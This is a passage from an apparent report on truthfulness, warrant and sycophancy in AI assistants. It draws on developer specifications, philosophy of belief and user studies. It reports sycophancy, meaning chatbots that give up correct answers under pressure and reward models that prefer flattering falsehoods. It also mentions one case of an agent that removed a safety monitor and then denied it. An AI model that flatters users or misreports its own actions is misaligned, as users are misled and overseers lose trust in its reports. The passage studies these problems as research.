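In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems to explicit standards of truthfulness. They distinguish truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means saying what one believes. Outsiders can check a system's truthfulness by comparing its statements with the world, but its honesty is hard to check if nobody knows what it believes or whether it believes anything.

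Because no system can avoid every error, "Truthful AI" suggests a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements the system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This is close to a minimum standard of warrant. The bakery praise fails it because the user's own figures showed a loss. A careful forecast that turned out wrong because the landlord unexpectedly cut the rent would pass.

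Evans and colleagues would also have institutions evaluate AI systems before and after release. People discourage one another from lying mostly through social norms, and partly through laws against fraud and perjury, but they think AI systems could meet stricter and more precise standards. Their proposal gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as false. They acknowledge this and warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. A public body could impose its mistakes on every assistant at once, unlike a company that only trains its own model to be accurate.

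### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

For now, developers mostly write their own standards. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have, and which it uses in training. The constitution treats honesty as part of ethics, which generally takes priority over being helpful when the two conflict. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, though it isn't one. Claude shouldn't mislead people with technically true statements or tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Care for the person should affect how Claude says something and what it emphasises, but doesn't permit deception.

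Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only for the reasons they would return to a trusted friend who cares about them. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase their use of it. They may rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, so the test for reliance is what people would judge beneficial on reflection. That test doesn't apply to factual claims.

Users can still ask Claude for harsh feedback, swearing, a one-sided essay or a role-play. None of this counts as lying, because the honesty rules cover only sincere assertions.

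OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes paying attention to people's circumstances and doing work they can rely on.

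Each rule in the Spec has a level that determines who can change it, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*. Nobody in a conversation can override a "Root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "System" rule. Developers who build on the model can change "Developer" rules, and users can lift "User" rules by asking explicitly. Context alone can override "Guidelines". In OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025), for example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing.

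The new version leaves most matters of style to users' preferences but is stricter about point of view. By default the model approaches questions objectively. A user can explicitly ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't take one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. A user can therefore ask for a speech in favour of the bakery, but the model shouldn't treat their excitement about the plan as a request for a favourable verdict.

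The Spec also rejects training for quick approval. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't fully anticipate (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). But it warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it.

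Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI cut the "Love humanity" section along with the style guidance, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Anthropic generally ranks honesty above helpfulness, while OpenAI starts from what the user is trying to achieve. Both approaches lead to the same answer about the bakery plan, because the user is trying to run a profitable shop and false praise doesn't help with that.

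Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. A week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Whether such an assistant would be cold

Some critics expect an assistant that puts warrant first to be unpleasant to use. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who warns that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the "perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption". Meng adds that people are probably sycophantic with one another too.

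But warrant applies to what a reply asserts, not to its tone. The assistant could tell the bakery's owner, "I can see why you're excited about this. At 1,500 loaves you'd be $1,500 a month short, so shall we see whether people near you would pay $6?" This is friendlier than a bare correction and just as accurate. Researchers have begun to test whether assistants can be warm without being deferential. Some compliments are claims, though, so "you have a real talent for business" needs evidence. People who enjoy such compliments will lose the unsupported ones, and a kind tone can't fully replace them.

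An assistant can also be kind by leaving things out. Someone whose father has just died may not want to know the survival rate for the treatment he refused, and they can ask if they do. But omissions can also mislead. Suppose a user asks whether their plan for a bakery will work, and the assistant says only that the street is busy, bread is popular and the costs add up correctly. All of this may be well supported, but the user would conclude that the plan will work. An assistant that puts warrant first therefore has to consider what its whole reply leads the user to believe about their question.

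Fiction and role-play are different, because nobody relies on them in the same way. If the user asks for a story about the bakery making them rich, the assistant can write one without any evidence. If they then ask whether that could really happen, they want an answer they can rely on. Similarly, the runner could have said, "Tell me I'll definitely finish. I know you can't know that." The assistant could then have said it with enthusiasm, and she wouldn't have mistaken it for a forecast.

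### Whether it would be useless or paternalist

Defenders of warrant can treat it as a limit on what an assistant may claim, and have the assistant choose the most useful reply within that limit. Warrant alone would be a seriously flawed standard, because an assistant could meet it with truths that help nobody, such as the one about accounting for ovens, or by answering "I don't know" to everything. The limit doesn't require certainty. If a user asks for a guess about next year's flour prices, the assistant can give one as long as it calls it a guess. DeVilling's ratio also counts excessive hedging as a fault.

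An assistant can tell someone that their plan loses money without putting its own standards above what they want, which is the charge of paternalism. The person is still free to go ahead and may have good reasons to. The assistant becomes paternalistic when it refuses to help with the lease or keeps repeating the warning. The Model Spec tells OpenAI's models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. 日本時事新聞 describes one of its examples, in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away and refusing outright both break the rules. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

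OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a more general reason for restraint. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. This is an argument against overriding people's choices, and it doesn't require an assistant to misinform them.

The runner's case is harder to answer, because she never asked the assistant to pretend. An assistant that put warrant first would have told her that her training had gone well and that she had a good chance. If that had left her so tense that she dropped out, the unsupported promise would have been better for her. Defenders of warrant can reply that the assistant couldn't have known this, and that the same promise might keep another runner going through chest pain. This reply relies on the benefits of warrant across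 many users, so it would no longer hold if an assistant could reliably tell which runners a false assurance would help. The argument from assertion would still apply, because even those runners would be relying on grounds that the assistant didn't have.

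## Can a response be good for someone and still not be warranted?

Few philosophers deny that a response can be good for someone without being warranted. A runner's confidence can help her even if she has no evidence for it, and a compliment can cheer someone whose work doesn't deserve it. Some philosophers hold that only evidence can be a reason to believe something. Others think that benefit can be a reason too, in which case the runner's confidence is reasonable.

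### The bribe and the cup of mud

The difference is easiest to see in attitudes other than belief. Suppose someone offers you $1,000 to admire a dull painting. You now have a reason to admire it if you could, but the painting is still just as dull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a demon threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. The threat makes the desire worth having without making the mud any more desirable.

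Philosophers call the bribe and the threat "reasons of the wrong kind" because they count in favour of having an attitude without showing that its object deserves it. A reason of the right kind to admire the painting must be something about the painting, such as its use of light.

An attitude is *fitting* when its object deserves it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that people confuse calling an attitude fitting with endorsing it in other ways, such as calling it prudent or morally right. You can think a joke at a funeral is funny and also think it would be wrong to laugh. Envy is fitting if a rival has something good that you lack, even if a decent person would try not to feel it. That envy is nasty doesn't mean the rival has nothing worth envying. Similarly, the fact that a compliment does someone good is no evidence that their work deserves it.

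On one view, a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in normal conditions. Defenders of fitting attitude theories say instead that a joke is funny if it *merits* amusement, so nearly everyone can laugh at something that isn't funny, and a person with an odd sense of humour may be a better judge than the crowd. We face the same choice in interpreting votes on AI responses. A perfectly run leaderboard can be wrong about which responses are good if a good response is one that merits people's preference, but not if it is simply one that people tend to prefer.

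Fitting attitude theorists still think that funniness depends on people. Creatures without a sense of humour would have no use for the idea of funniness. People's laughter therefore has some authority about whether a joke is funny that their approval doesn't have about whether a dose of a drug is safe, since the dose is safe or dangerous whatever anyone thinks of it.

### Praise and sympathy

Fittingness extends the idea of warrant beyond factual statements. Much of what an assistant writes is praise, encouragement or sympathy, which responds to something in the user's life. If a user writes that their mother died this morning, "I'm so sorry" fits, and the assistant doesn't have to check any facts first. The same words in the same solemn tone don't fit when a user's parcel is a day late, though the user may well like them.

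One reply can contain both fitting sympathy and an unsupported claim. Suppose a user describes a row with their sister. Sympathy is fitting if the message shows that they are upset. But if the assistant adds "Your sister treated you terribly", it is making a claim about the sister after hearing only one side. The user may find the sympathy and the claim equally comforting.

Praise can also be reasonable when the person doesn't merit it, just as a well-supported belief can be false. A teacher who praises a fine essay has good grounds for doing so, even if the pupil turns out to have copied it. An assistant that praises someone's work is in the same position, so its praise should be judged by the evidence it had at the time.

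In *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, Berker (2022) argues that fittingness is a basic kind of assessment, separate from both how good something is and whether anyone must or may do it. He classes "warranted" and "justified" as terms of fittingness, alongside "admirable" and "blameworthy". He thinks most philosophers wrongly treat fittingness as a kind of goodness or requirement.

Berker also points out that what you are required to do depends on your other options, while how good something is generally doesn't. If only one antidote would save a life, you have to give it. If a second would work just as well, you don't have to give the first, though it is just as good as before. So even if an unwarranted compliment does a user some good, it doesn't follow that an assistant ought to give it, since a warranted reply might do as much good.

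### What a faculty is for

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga built this distinction into his theory of knowledge. He used "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, which is more demanding than the sense in this report. Graham, who has developed a similar theory, uses the word roughly as most philosophers use "justification". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* sets out Plantinga's four main conditions for a warranted belief:

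1. The mental faculties that produce the belief are working properly.
2. Those faculties aim at producing true beliefs.
3. Their design is good, meaning that when they work properly in suitable surroundings, the resulting beliefs are likely to be true.
4. The believer is in suitable surroundings.

"Design" need not imply a designer. Plantinga believed that God designed human faculties, but other philosophers give the same role to evolution.

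Two of his cases show why he requires faculties to work properly. In one, an ageing forest ranger doesn't realize that he has become too deaf to hear the wind chimes outside his hut, and he sometimes hallucinates their sound. One day he hallucinates it while the chimes are actually ringing, and concludes that the wind is blowing. He is right, but he doesn't know that the wind is blowing. In the other case, Sam has a brain lesion that gives him mostly false beliefs but also makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. That belief is true every time the lesion produces it, but Sam still doesn't know that he has a lesion.

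The condition about aiming at truth matters most for the question of benefit. Suppose that seriously ill people have a built-in tendency to expect recovery whatever their doctors tell them, and that it evolved because hopeful people looked after themselves better. When such a person comes to expect recovery, the tendency is working properly, but its purpose is to keep people going, not to inform them of their chances. On Plantinga's account, the belief therefore has no warrant, even though a healthy mind can produce it and it can help the person who has it.

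A response can be good for someone and still not be warranted, even by the least demanding standard of warrant. *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (Graham, 2023) distinguishes five grades of warrant. The most demanding requires that the process that formed the belief couldn't have produced a false one in any possible world. The least demanding doesn't even require normal surroundings, so someone kidnapped by aliens and wired to a computer that feeds them false experiences can still have it. But even that grade requires a process whose function is to form true beliefs reliably, and a tendency that exists only to comfort people doesn't have that function.

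### False beliefs that help

Whether people have tendencies like this is a further question. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett look for false beliefs that evolution might have equipped people to hold because the beliefs themselves were useful. They work by elimination and reject most of the candidates.

Delusions, lucky mistakes and the false beliefs of people who are lied to are not good examples of false beliefs that evolved because they help the believer. Delusions come from a breakdown, as when a patient with a dementing illness took his own reflection for a stranger because his brain was malfunctioning. Lucky mistakes don't qualify because evolution works on what helps in general. The philosopher Stephen Stich gives the example of Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies when it crashes. He would have lived if he had wrongly thought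 it left at 8:45, but nobody does better in general by getting flight times wrong. When a liar succeeds, the victim's false belief benefits someone else.

Other candidates for beneficial false beliefs fail because they aren't beliefs. A visitor who trembles on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon doesn't think she is about to fall. An animal that runs from every rustle doesn't have to believe that each one is a predator, since running may just be a sensible policy. McKay and Dennett also require that the benefit come from the falsehood itself. They contrast this with a wide-angle car mirror, which makes other cars look further away than they are. Drivers benefit from the wider view and put up with the distortion.

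Only positive illusions pass all these tests. These are people's tendencies to overrate their own qualities, their control over events and their prospects. McKay and Dennett conclude that evolution predisposes people to such illusions because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

Several of the researchers who replied when the article appeared in 2009 doubted even these. Ruth Millikan questioned whether positive illusions meet the criteria. Carol Dweck objected that they often do harm, aren't universal and may be by-products of something else. Owen Flanagan argued that some of them are hopes or "can do" attitudes, not beliefs. The runner, for instance, can hope to finish the marathon and train as if that will happen, while accepting that it probably won't. If hope is what helps, an assistant can encourage it without asserting anything false.

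McKay and Dennett also explain why it is hard to keep helping people by misinforming them. They imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast to give its owner extra time. The trick works until the owner notices and starts subtracting ten minutes. Grade inflation fails in the same way, because people learn what a B+ now means. A constant error is easy to correct for. As the philosophers W.V. Quine and J.S. Ullian observed, you could learn as much from someone who always lied as from someone who never did, but nothing from someone who mixed truth and lies at random. An assistant that praises good and bad plans alike is closer to the random case, because users can't work out how good a plan is by discounting the praise.

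The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti adds that an irrational belief can help a person gain knowledge. In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs* (2020), she calls a belief epistemically innocent if it brings a significant benefit of this kind that the person couldn't have got in a better way. For example, someone with a devastating injury may believe, against all the evidence, that a partner who left still loves them. The delusion may hold off a depression that would have isolated them from other people, and so from most of what they could learn. Bortolotti doesn't claim that this makes the belief rational or well supported. Her account does little to justify ordinary flattery, because a user who could have got the same encouragement from an accurate reply had a better way to get it.

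### Whether a history of benefit can produce warrant

A particular belief can therefore be useful without being warranted. But warrant might still depend on past usefulness. People have eyes because seeing helped their ancestors survive, and perhaps that long history of benefit is why they have good grounds for believing what they see.

*The Function of Perception* (Graham, 2014) quotes the philosopher of mind Tyler Burge's claim that there is a "root mismatch" between representing the world correctly and succeeding biologically. Accuracy depends on whether a perception matches the thing perceived, whereas evolution responds only to survival and reproduction. Burge imagines an animal like a rabbit that often bolts when there is no predator nearby. Each sprint keeps it fit, which helps it escape when a predator does come. Its false alarms are mistakes about the world, but Burge doesn't consider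 them biological failures.

Graham agrees that evolution doesn't favour accuracy for its own sake, but replies that it doesn't favour anything else for its own sake either, apart from survival and reproduction. White fur might be useless in another habitat, but polar bears have it because it hides them from their prey, so hiding them is its function. Likewise, vision helps animals find food and avoid cliffs because it is accurate. The rabbit's alarm can function both to keep the animal fit and to inform it where predators are. A false alarm gives the rabbit some exercise but doesn't inform it. An alarm that put a real predator in the wrong place could send even a very fit rabbit towards the predator.

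Graham's reply is convincing about biological functions, but benefit and accuracy are still different things. Burge argues in *Entitlement* that any belief or perception could be useful but inaccurate, or accurate but harmful. Because the purpose of a belief is to be true, a false belief fails in one respect however much good it does. Graham can accept that some falsehoods are useful. On his theory, a history of benefit supports warrant only when the benefit came from accuracy.

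Mona Simion objects to the appeal to history, arguing that a history of biological benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a justified belief. A famous thought experiment shows why it might not be necessary. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles a perfect copy of a man. This "Swampman" has no ancestors and no past, but when he looks at a tree, he seems to have as good a reason as anyone to believe that it is there. Plantinga and others reply that he is right only by accident. Graham prefers to broaden the account of where functions come from, so that a creature could also acquire them by learning during its lifetime.

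As for whether benefit is sufficient for warrant, built-in optimism could, over thousands of years, have helped seriously ill people survive without making anyone's recovery more likely than their evidence suggested. Graham's theory already excludes that case, since it requires a process to have persisted because it reliably produced true beliefs. In *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, Simion (2025) goes further by treating generating knowledge as the central function in this area and deriving the standards for good belief from it. All three philosophers therefore deny that benefit alone is enough for warrant.

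### The case for believing what helps

Pragmatists about belief think this discussion leaves out the question of whether a person might have good reason to believe something unwarranted, even if only evidence makes a belief warranted.

The modern debate began with an 1877 essay by the mathematician W.K. Clifford, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) recounts. Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his ship is no longer safe. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself into sincere confidence in the ship and sells the tickets. The ship sinks with everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely, but judges the owner just as guilty. This matches the verdict on the lucky praise for the bakery. Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

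William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, replied in 1896 that this rule would sometimes be a disaster. He thought people may believe without sufficient evidence, and sometimes should, but only if the question is momentous, they find both answers believable, they can't avoid choosing, and there is no compelling evidence either way. He was especially interested in cases where believing something helps to make it true, such as a cancer patient whose faith in recovery improves the odds. His conditions are narrower than his reputation suggests. If doctors have good figures showing that one patient in five recovers, there is evidence to go on, and James probably wouldn't let the patient set it aside.

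Rinard (2015) argues in *Against the New Evidentialists* that the benefits of a belief can be a reason to hold it. She imagines a patient with about a 20% chance of recovering if they believe they will survive and about a 5% chance if they don't. This seems to be an excellent reason for the patient to believe they will survive, even though it isn't evidence that they will, since they probably won't either way. She also cites the argument that nobody can sincerely promise to give up smoking without believing that they will succeed, though they may know that most people fail. Rinard holds that evidence never gives anyone a reason to believe something merely because it is evidence. On her view, people should follow evidence because doing so is usually good for them.

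*Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (Reisner, 2016) traces the current debate to Stich, who described a man named Harry who died in a plane crash because he was right about when his flight left. Had he believed it left an hour later, he would have missed it and survived. Stich's own argument for pragmatism has had less influence than one might expect, and Reisner suspects this is because it rests on disputed claims about truth and reference. Reisner separates pragmatic reasons that agree with the reasons truth provides from those that conflict with them, and gives an example of how evidence can run out.

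In one thought experiment, a machine scans your brain to find out what number you expect it to display next. If you expect a number *n* above zero, it displays *n*/2 + 1. If you expect zero or less, it displays *n*/2 − 1. If you have no expectation, it displays 16. You know these rules. Expecting 28 produces 15, and expecting 15 produces 8.5, so you would be wrong each time. Having no opinion doesn't help, because you would realise that 16 was coming, and expecting 16 produces 9. The only numbers you can correctly expect are 2 and −2. No evidence favours either one before you believe it, but you plainly ought to settle on one of them. If someone offered you $100 for picking 2, you could pick it for the money without going against any evidence. This supports a modest pragmatism, in which benefit settles what evidence leaves open. It doesn't support believing something against the evidence,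 such as that a loss-making bakery will make money.

### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief, used to support this by arguing that people can't believe things at will. For example, someone offered $1,000 to believe on a Wednesday that it is Tuesday couldn't do it. Reisner answers that people can't believe things at will even when the evidence is good, so if reasons for belief required that sort of control, there wouldn't be any. And if a belief only has to be physically possible, almost any belief would qualify, since hypnosis or a knock on the head could produce it.

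Nishi Shah, a more recent evidentialist, argues that a genuine reason for a belief must be able to lead a person directly to that belief. Someone who accepts Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good bet doesn't thereby believe in God. At most they start going to church and hope that belief will follow. Thomas Kelly, another recent evidentialist, argues that if Pascal's convert later decides the bet was a bad one, they will still believe in God for a while, which suggests that the belief was never based on the bet.

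Rinard replies with an example. You are going snowshoeing, and wool socks will keep your feet warmer than cotton ones. Knowing this isn't enough to get the wool socks on your feet, because you still have to take them out of the drawer and put them on. If your feet later get too hot, the socks stay on until you stop and take off your snowshoes. Comfort therefore fails both Shah's test and Kelly's, even though it was obviously your reason for wearing wool. Her reply defeats these two arguments, but she doesn't think it should convert a committed evidentialist, and she doubts that either side has an argument that could persuade the other.

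Evidentialists can also use the cup of mud example. The patient's better odds are a reason to *get themselves* to believe that they will survive, just as the demon's threat is a reason to get yourself to desire mud, but the odds aren't evidence that the patient will survive. A pragmatist can agree with all of that. Rinard herself says that the odds she describes aren't evidence of survival, and she denies only that evidence has priority. So the two sides agree that the belief would be helpful and poorly supported, but disagree about what the patient should believe.

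The pragmatists' examples also differ from flattery in who makes the decision. Rinard's patient has learned both figures and is deciding what to do about their own beliefs. When an assistant gives a user false odds, someone else has weighed the benefit for the user and withheld the real figures. Pragmatism about one's own beliefs doesn't by itself justify doing that to another person.

### A patient with a one-in-five chance

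Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of recovering from an illness. If they believe the chance is 60%, they take their medicine more regularly, which raises the real chance to 25%.

| What the patient believes | Real chance of recovery | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | None |
| 60% | 25% | 35 points |

The false belief is worth having on these figures, since five more patients in every hundred would recover. But it is still badly wrong, because the extra confidence raised the real chance of recovery by 5 points and would have had to raise it by 40 to make the belief true. Of a hundred patients who believed this, 75 wouldn't recover, and some of them might have spent their last months differently if they had known the odds.

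Could the belief correct itself, as in the game with the machine? Suppose that every 8 points of extra optimism add 1 point to the real chance:

Real chance = 20 + (believed chance − 20)/8

The benefit lasts only while the patient doesn't understand where it comes from. A patient who did understand would see that believing they have a 60% chance gives them a real chance of 25%. If they then believed 25%, the real chance would fall to about 20.6%, and if they kept correcting themselves they would end up at 20%, the only accurate belief.

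But the medicine improves the patient's chance of recovery, not their belief in a particular number. A doctor or an assistant could say, "About one in five people with this illness recover. If you take every dose, your chance is nearer one in four." A patient who is persuaded by this and takes every dose gets the full 25% chance and has an accurate belief about it. The claim that taking every dose helps needs its own evidence. It isn't enough to observe that people who take their medicine regularly recover more often, because they may be healthier to begin with.

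The true sentence may persuade fewer people than the false one. If it achieves four-fifths of the improvement, the average chance rises to 24%, and one fewer patient in every hundred recovers than with the false sentence. If it achieves half, 2.5 fewer recover. Someone who puts warrant first has to accept that loss or show that honesty makes up for it elsewhere, for instance in how those who don't recover use their time. But the loss is smaller than the 5 points in the table, which are the difference between the false belief and no encouragement at all. Berker's point about alternatives implies that the falsehood should instead be compared with the best warranted reply.

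In some cases, no warranted reply may bring the same benefit as a comforting falsehood. Rinard doesn't say how believing in survival improves her patient's odds. Accurate advice might achieve the same if the belief works by changing what the patient does, but not if the belief itself improves the odds. If Flanagan is right, hope might bring some of the same benefit, but nothing guarantees it. Philosophers can show that the two standards may conflict, but we need experiments to learn how often a warranted reply can replace a comforting falsehood.

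### When approval decides which habits survive

Most of these theories are about creatures with beliefs, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. Vardi and Sedoc have to adapt the idea of warrant to apply it to a model's recommendations. But one part of the debate over function applies to models more easily, because it concerns how a habit comes to have a purpose.

Graham accepts the philosopher Justin Garson's theory that trial and error can create functions. If someone tries several ways of doing something and keeps one because of what it achieves, then achieving that is its function. Garson applies the theory to brain connections that survive while others disappear. Training an assistant on people's choices resembles this process because it strengthens the ways of answering that people liked. On this theory, the function of those ways of answering is to win approval.

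The assistant's answers might also have the function of being accurate, for the same reason that a polar bear's fur has the function of hiding it. If raters preferred certain answers because they were correct, then correctness partly explains why the assistant now answers that way. This is more plausible for the bakery's arithmetic than for forecasts of sourdough demand, where a confident tone could explain the raters' choices just as well. So an assistant's answers could have the function of being accurate on one topic and not on another, even though they sound the same on both.

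An assistant's purpose can come from design as well as from training. On Graham's account, people can give a thing a function by designing it for something, as engineers do with aeroplanes. A developer who sets out to build an accurate assistant gives it that function even if the ratings favour less accurate answers. If the assistant then flatters users, it is malfunctioning by its developer's standard while doing what its training rewarded. Developers also reward answers that a program has found to be correct, so training selects partly for accuracy.

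An answer can still be true and useful as a guide even if user approval shaped the habit that produced it, but the fact that the assistant gave it is only weak evidence for it. Users may have better evidence. A baker who does the sums has good grounds for believing that the plan loses money, whatever the assistant was trained to say.

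## Do ratings and engagement track accuracy?

A thumbs-up can be evidence that a reply is right, but it doesn't show whether the user checked the reply or liked its tone.

What a developer can learn about accuracy from a rating depends on how often users approve of right answers and of wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets half its answers right. If users approve of 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, an answer with a thumbs-up has a 75% chance of being right. If they approve of 80% of each, a thumbs-up carries no information about accuracy. If they approve of wrong answers more often than right ones, an answer with a thumbs-up is more likely to be wrong than right.

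To find out which of these is closest to the truth, researchers need to study users as well as models. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the sycophancy research it reviewed had explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour.

### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both. They made four versions of a GPT-5.4-mini chatbot that differed only in their hidden instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree even when it had doubts, and never say the user was wrong. The baseline version had no extra instructions.

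The researchers first ran all four through standard tests. In one, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. In another, the chatbot heard the same personal conflict from each side, and the researchers counted how often it told both people they weren't in the wrong.

| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after pressure | Sided with both people |
|---|---|---|---|
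| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The four did about equally well on general knowledge, so the instructions hadn't reduced it in any of them. They differed in whether they kept a correct answer when someone objected to it.

The baseline was already quite sycophantic. On one set of questions, it matched the user's opinion 71.7% of the time, and the objective version did so 54.8% of the time. A chatbot that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than the hard-sycophantic version's did.

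Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot from one to five.

Participants rated the objective version worst. It averaged 3.66 for treating people's views with respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Participants rated it clearly below all three other versions on respect and satisfaction, and below the baseline on trust.

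Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the baseline and either sycophantic version on any of these ratings, although accuracy under pressure ranged from 59.6% to 8.7% across these three versions. A developer choosing among all four versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most reliable one and had little reason to prefer the baseline to a version that gave up nearly every right answer.

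The ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred false answers, because the policy questions had no answer key and the accuracy scores came from separate tests that participants never saw. The ratings may also reflect the chatbots' manner more than their disagreement with users, since the objective version was told to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Their result shows that ratings from ordinary conversations can fail to reflect a very large difference in reliability, but it doesn't show how people would have rated the chatbots after catching them in an error.

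### What the accurate version achieved

Naveed and Fain found little sign that the objective version helped people more, which makes its lower ratings harder to dismiss. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, though the evidence for this difference weakened after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes. Losing some confidence can be a reasonable response to a good objection, but it is probably unpleasant.

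In a second study, another 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the chatbot and revised the draft themselves. A different language model graded the drafts from zero to five, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

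Emails improved by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. After adjusting for first-draft quality, the researchers found no detectable difference in the final emails. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, versus about 7 with the soft-sycophantic version, but the extra words didn't make the emails measurably better.

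Someone who favours user approval could fairly say that the objective version was less pleasant and no more useful. That may be true for short emails, a task that Naveed and Fain suggest was too easy for some participants to reveal much difference. It is less likely when a user is wrong about something important and needs the assistant to hold its position.

### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

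Hall and Hart (2026) asked people about learning as well as enjoyment. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that Hall and Hart's 438 participants each chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they thought, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

People who used the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot's effects were close to those of the affirming one, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that their baseline was already agreeable.

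People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and Lee points out that the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. It also covered only a single conversation on one kind of problem. But it suggests that the question a developer asks can change which chatbot users rate higher. The affirming chatbot would do better on "Did you enjoy this?" and the challenging one on "Did you learn anything?" A thumbs-up doesn't show which question the user is answering.

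### What raters choose

Developers train assistants more on choices between two answers than on satisfaction surveys, and these choices favour accuracy to some extent. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views, and then used those features to predict the crowdworkers' choices.

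Their predictions were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The raters therefore rewarded both accuracy and agreement, which becomes a problem only when the two conflict.

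Sharma and colleagues created that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a sycophantic reply that agreed persuasively. To make each sycophantic reply convincing, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

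The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction gives the user no reasons and a longer reply may be better in other ways. Corrections with explanations usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies. But for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

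Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they had no pride at stake because the misconceptions were supposedly someone else's. Not knowing the answer explains their mistakes better than wanting to hear that they were right. A user who holds the misconception may be affected by both.

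### Agreeing with people who are right

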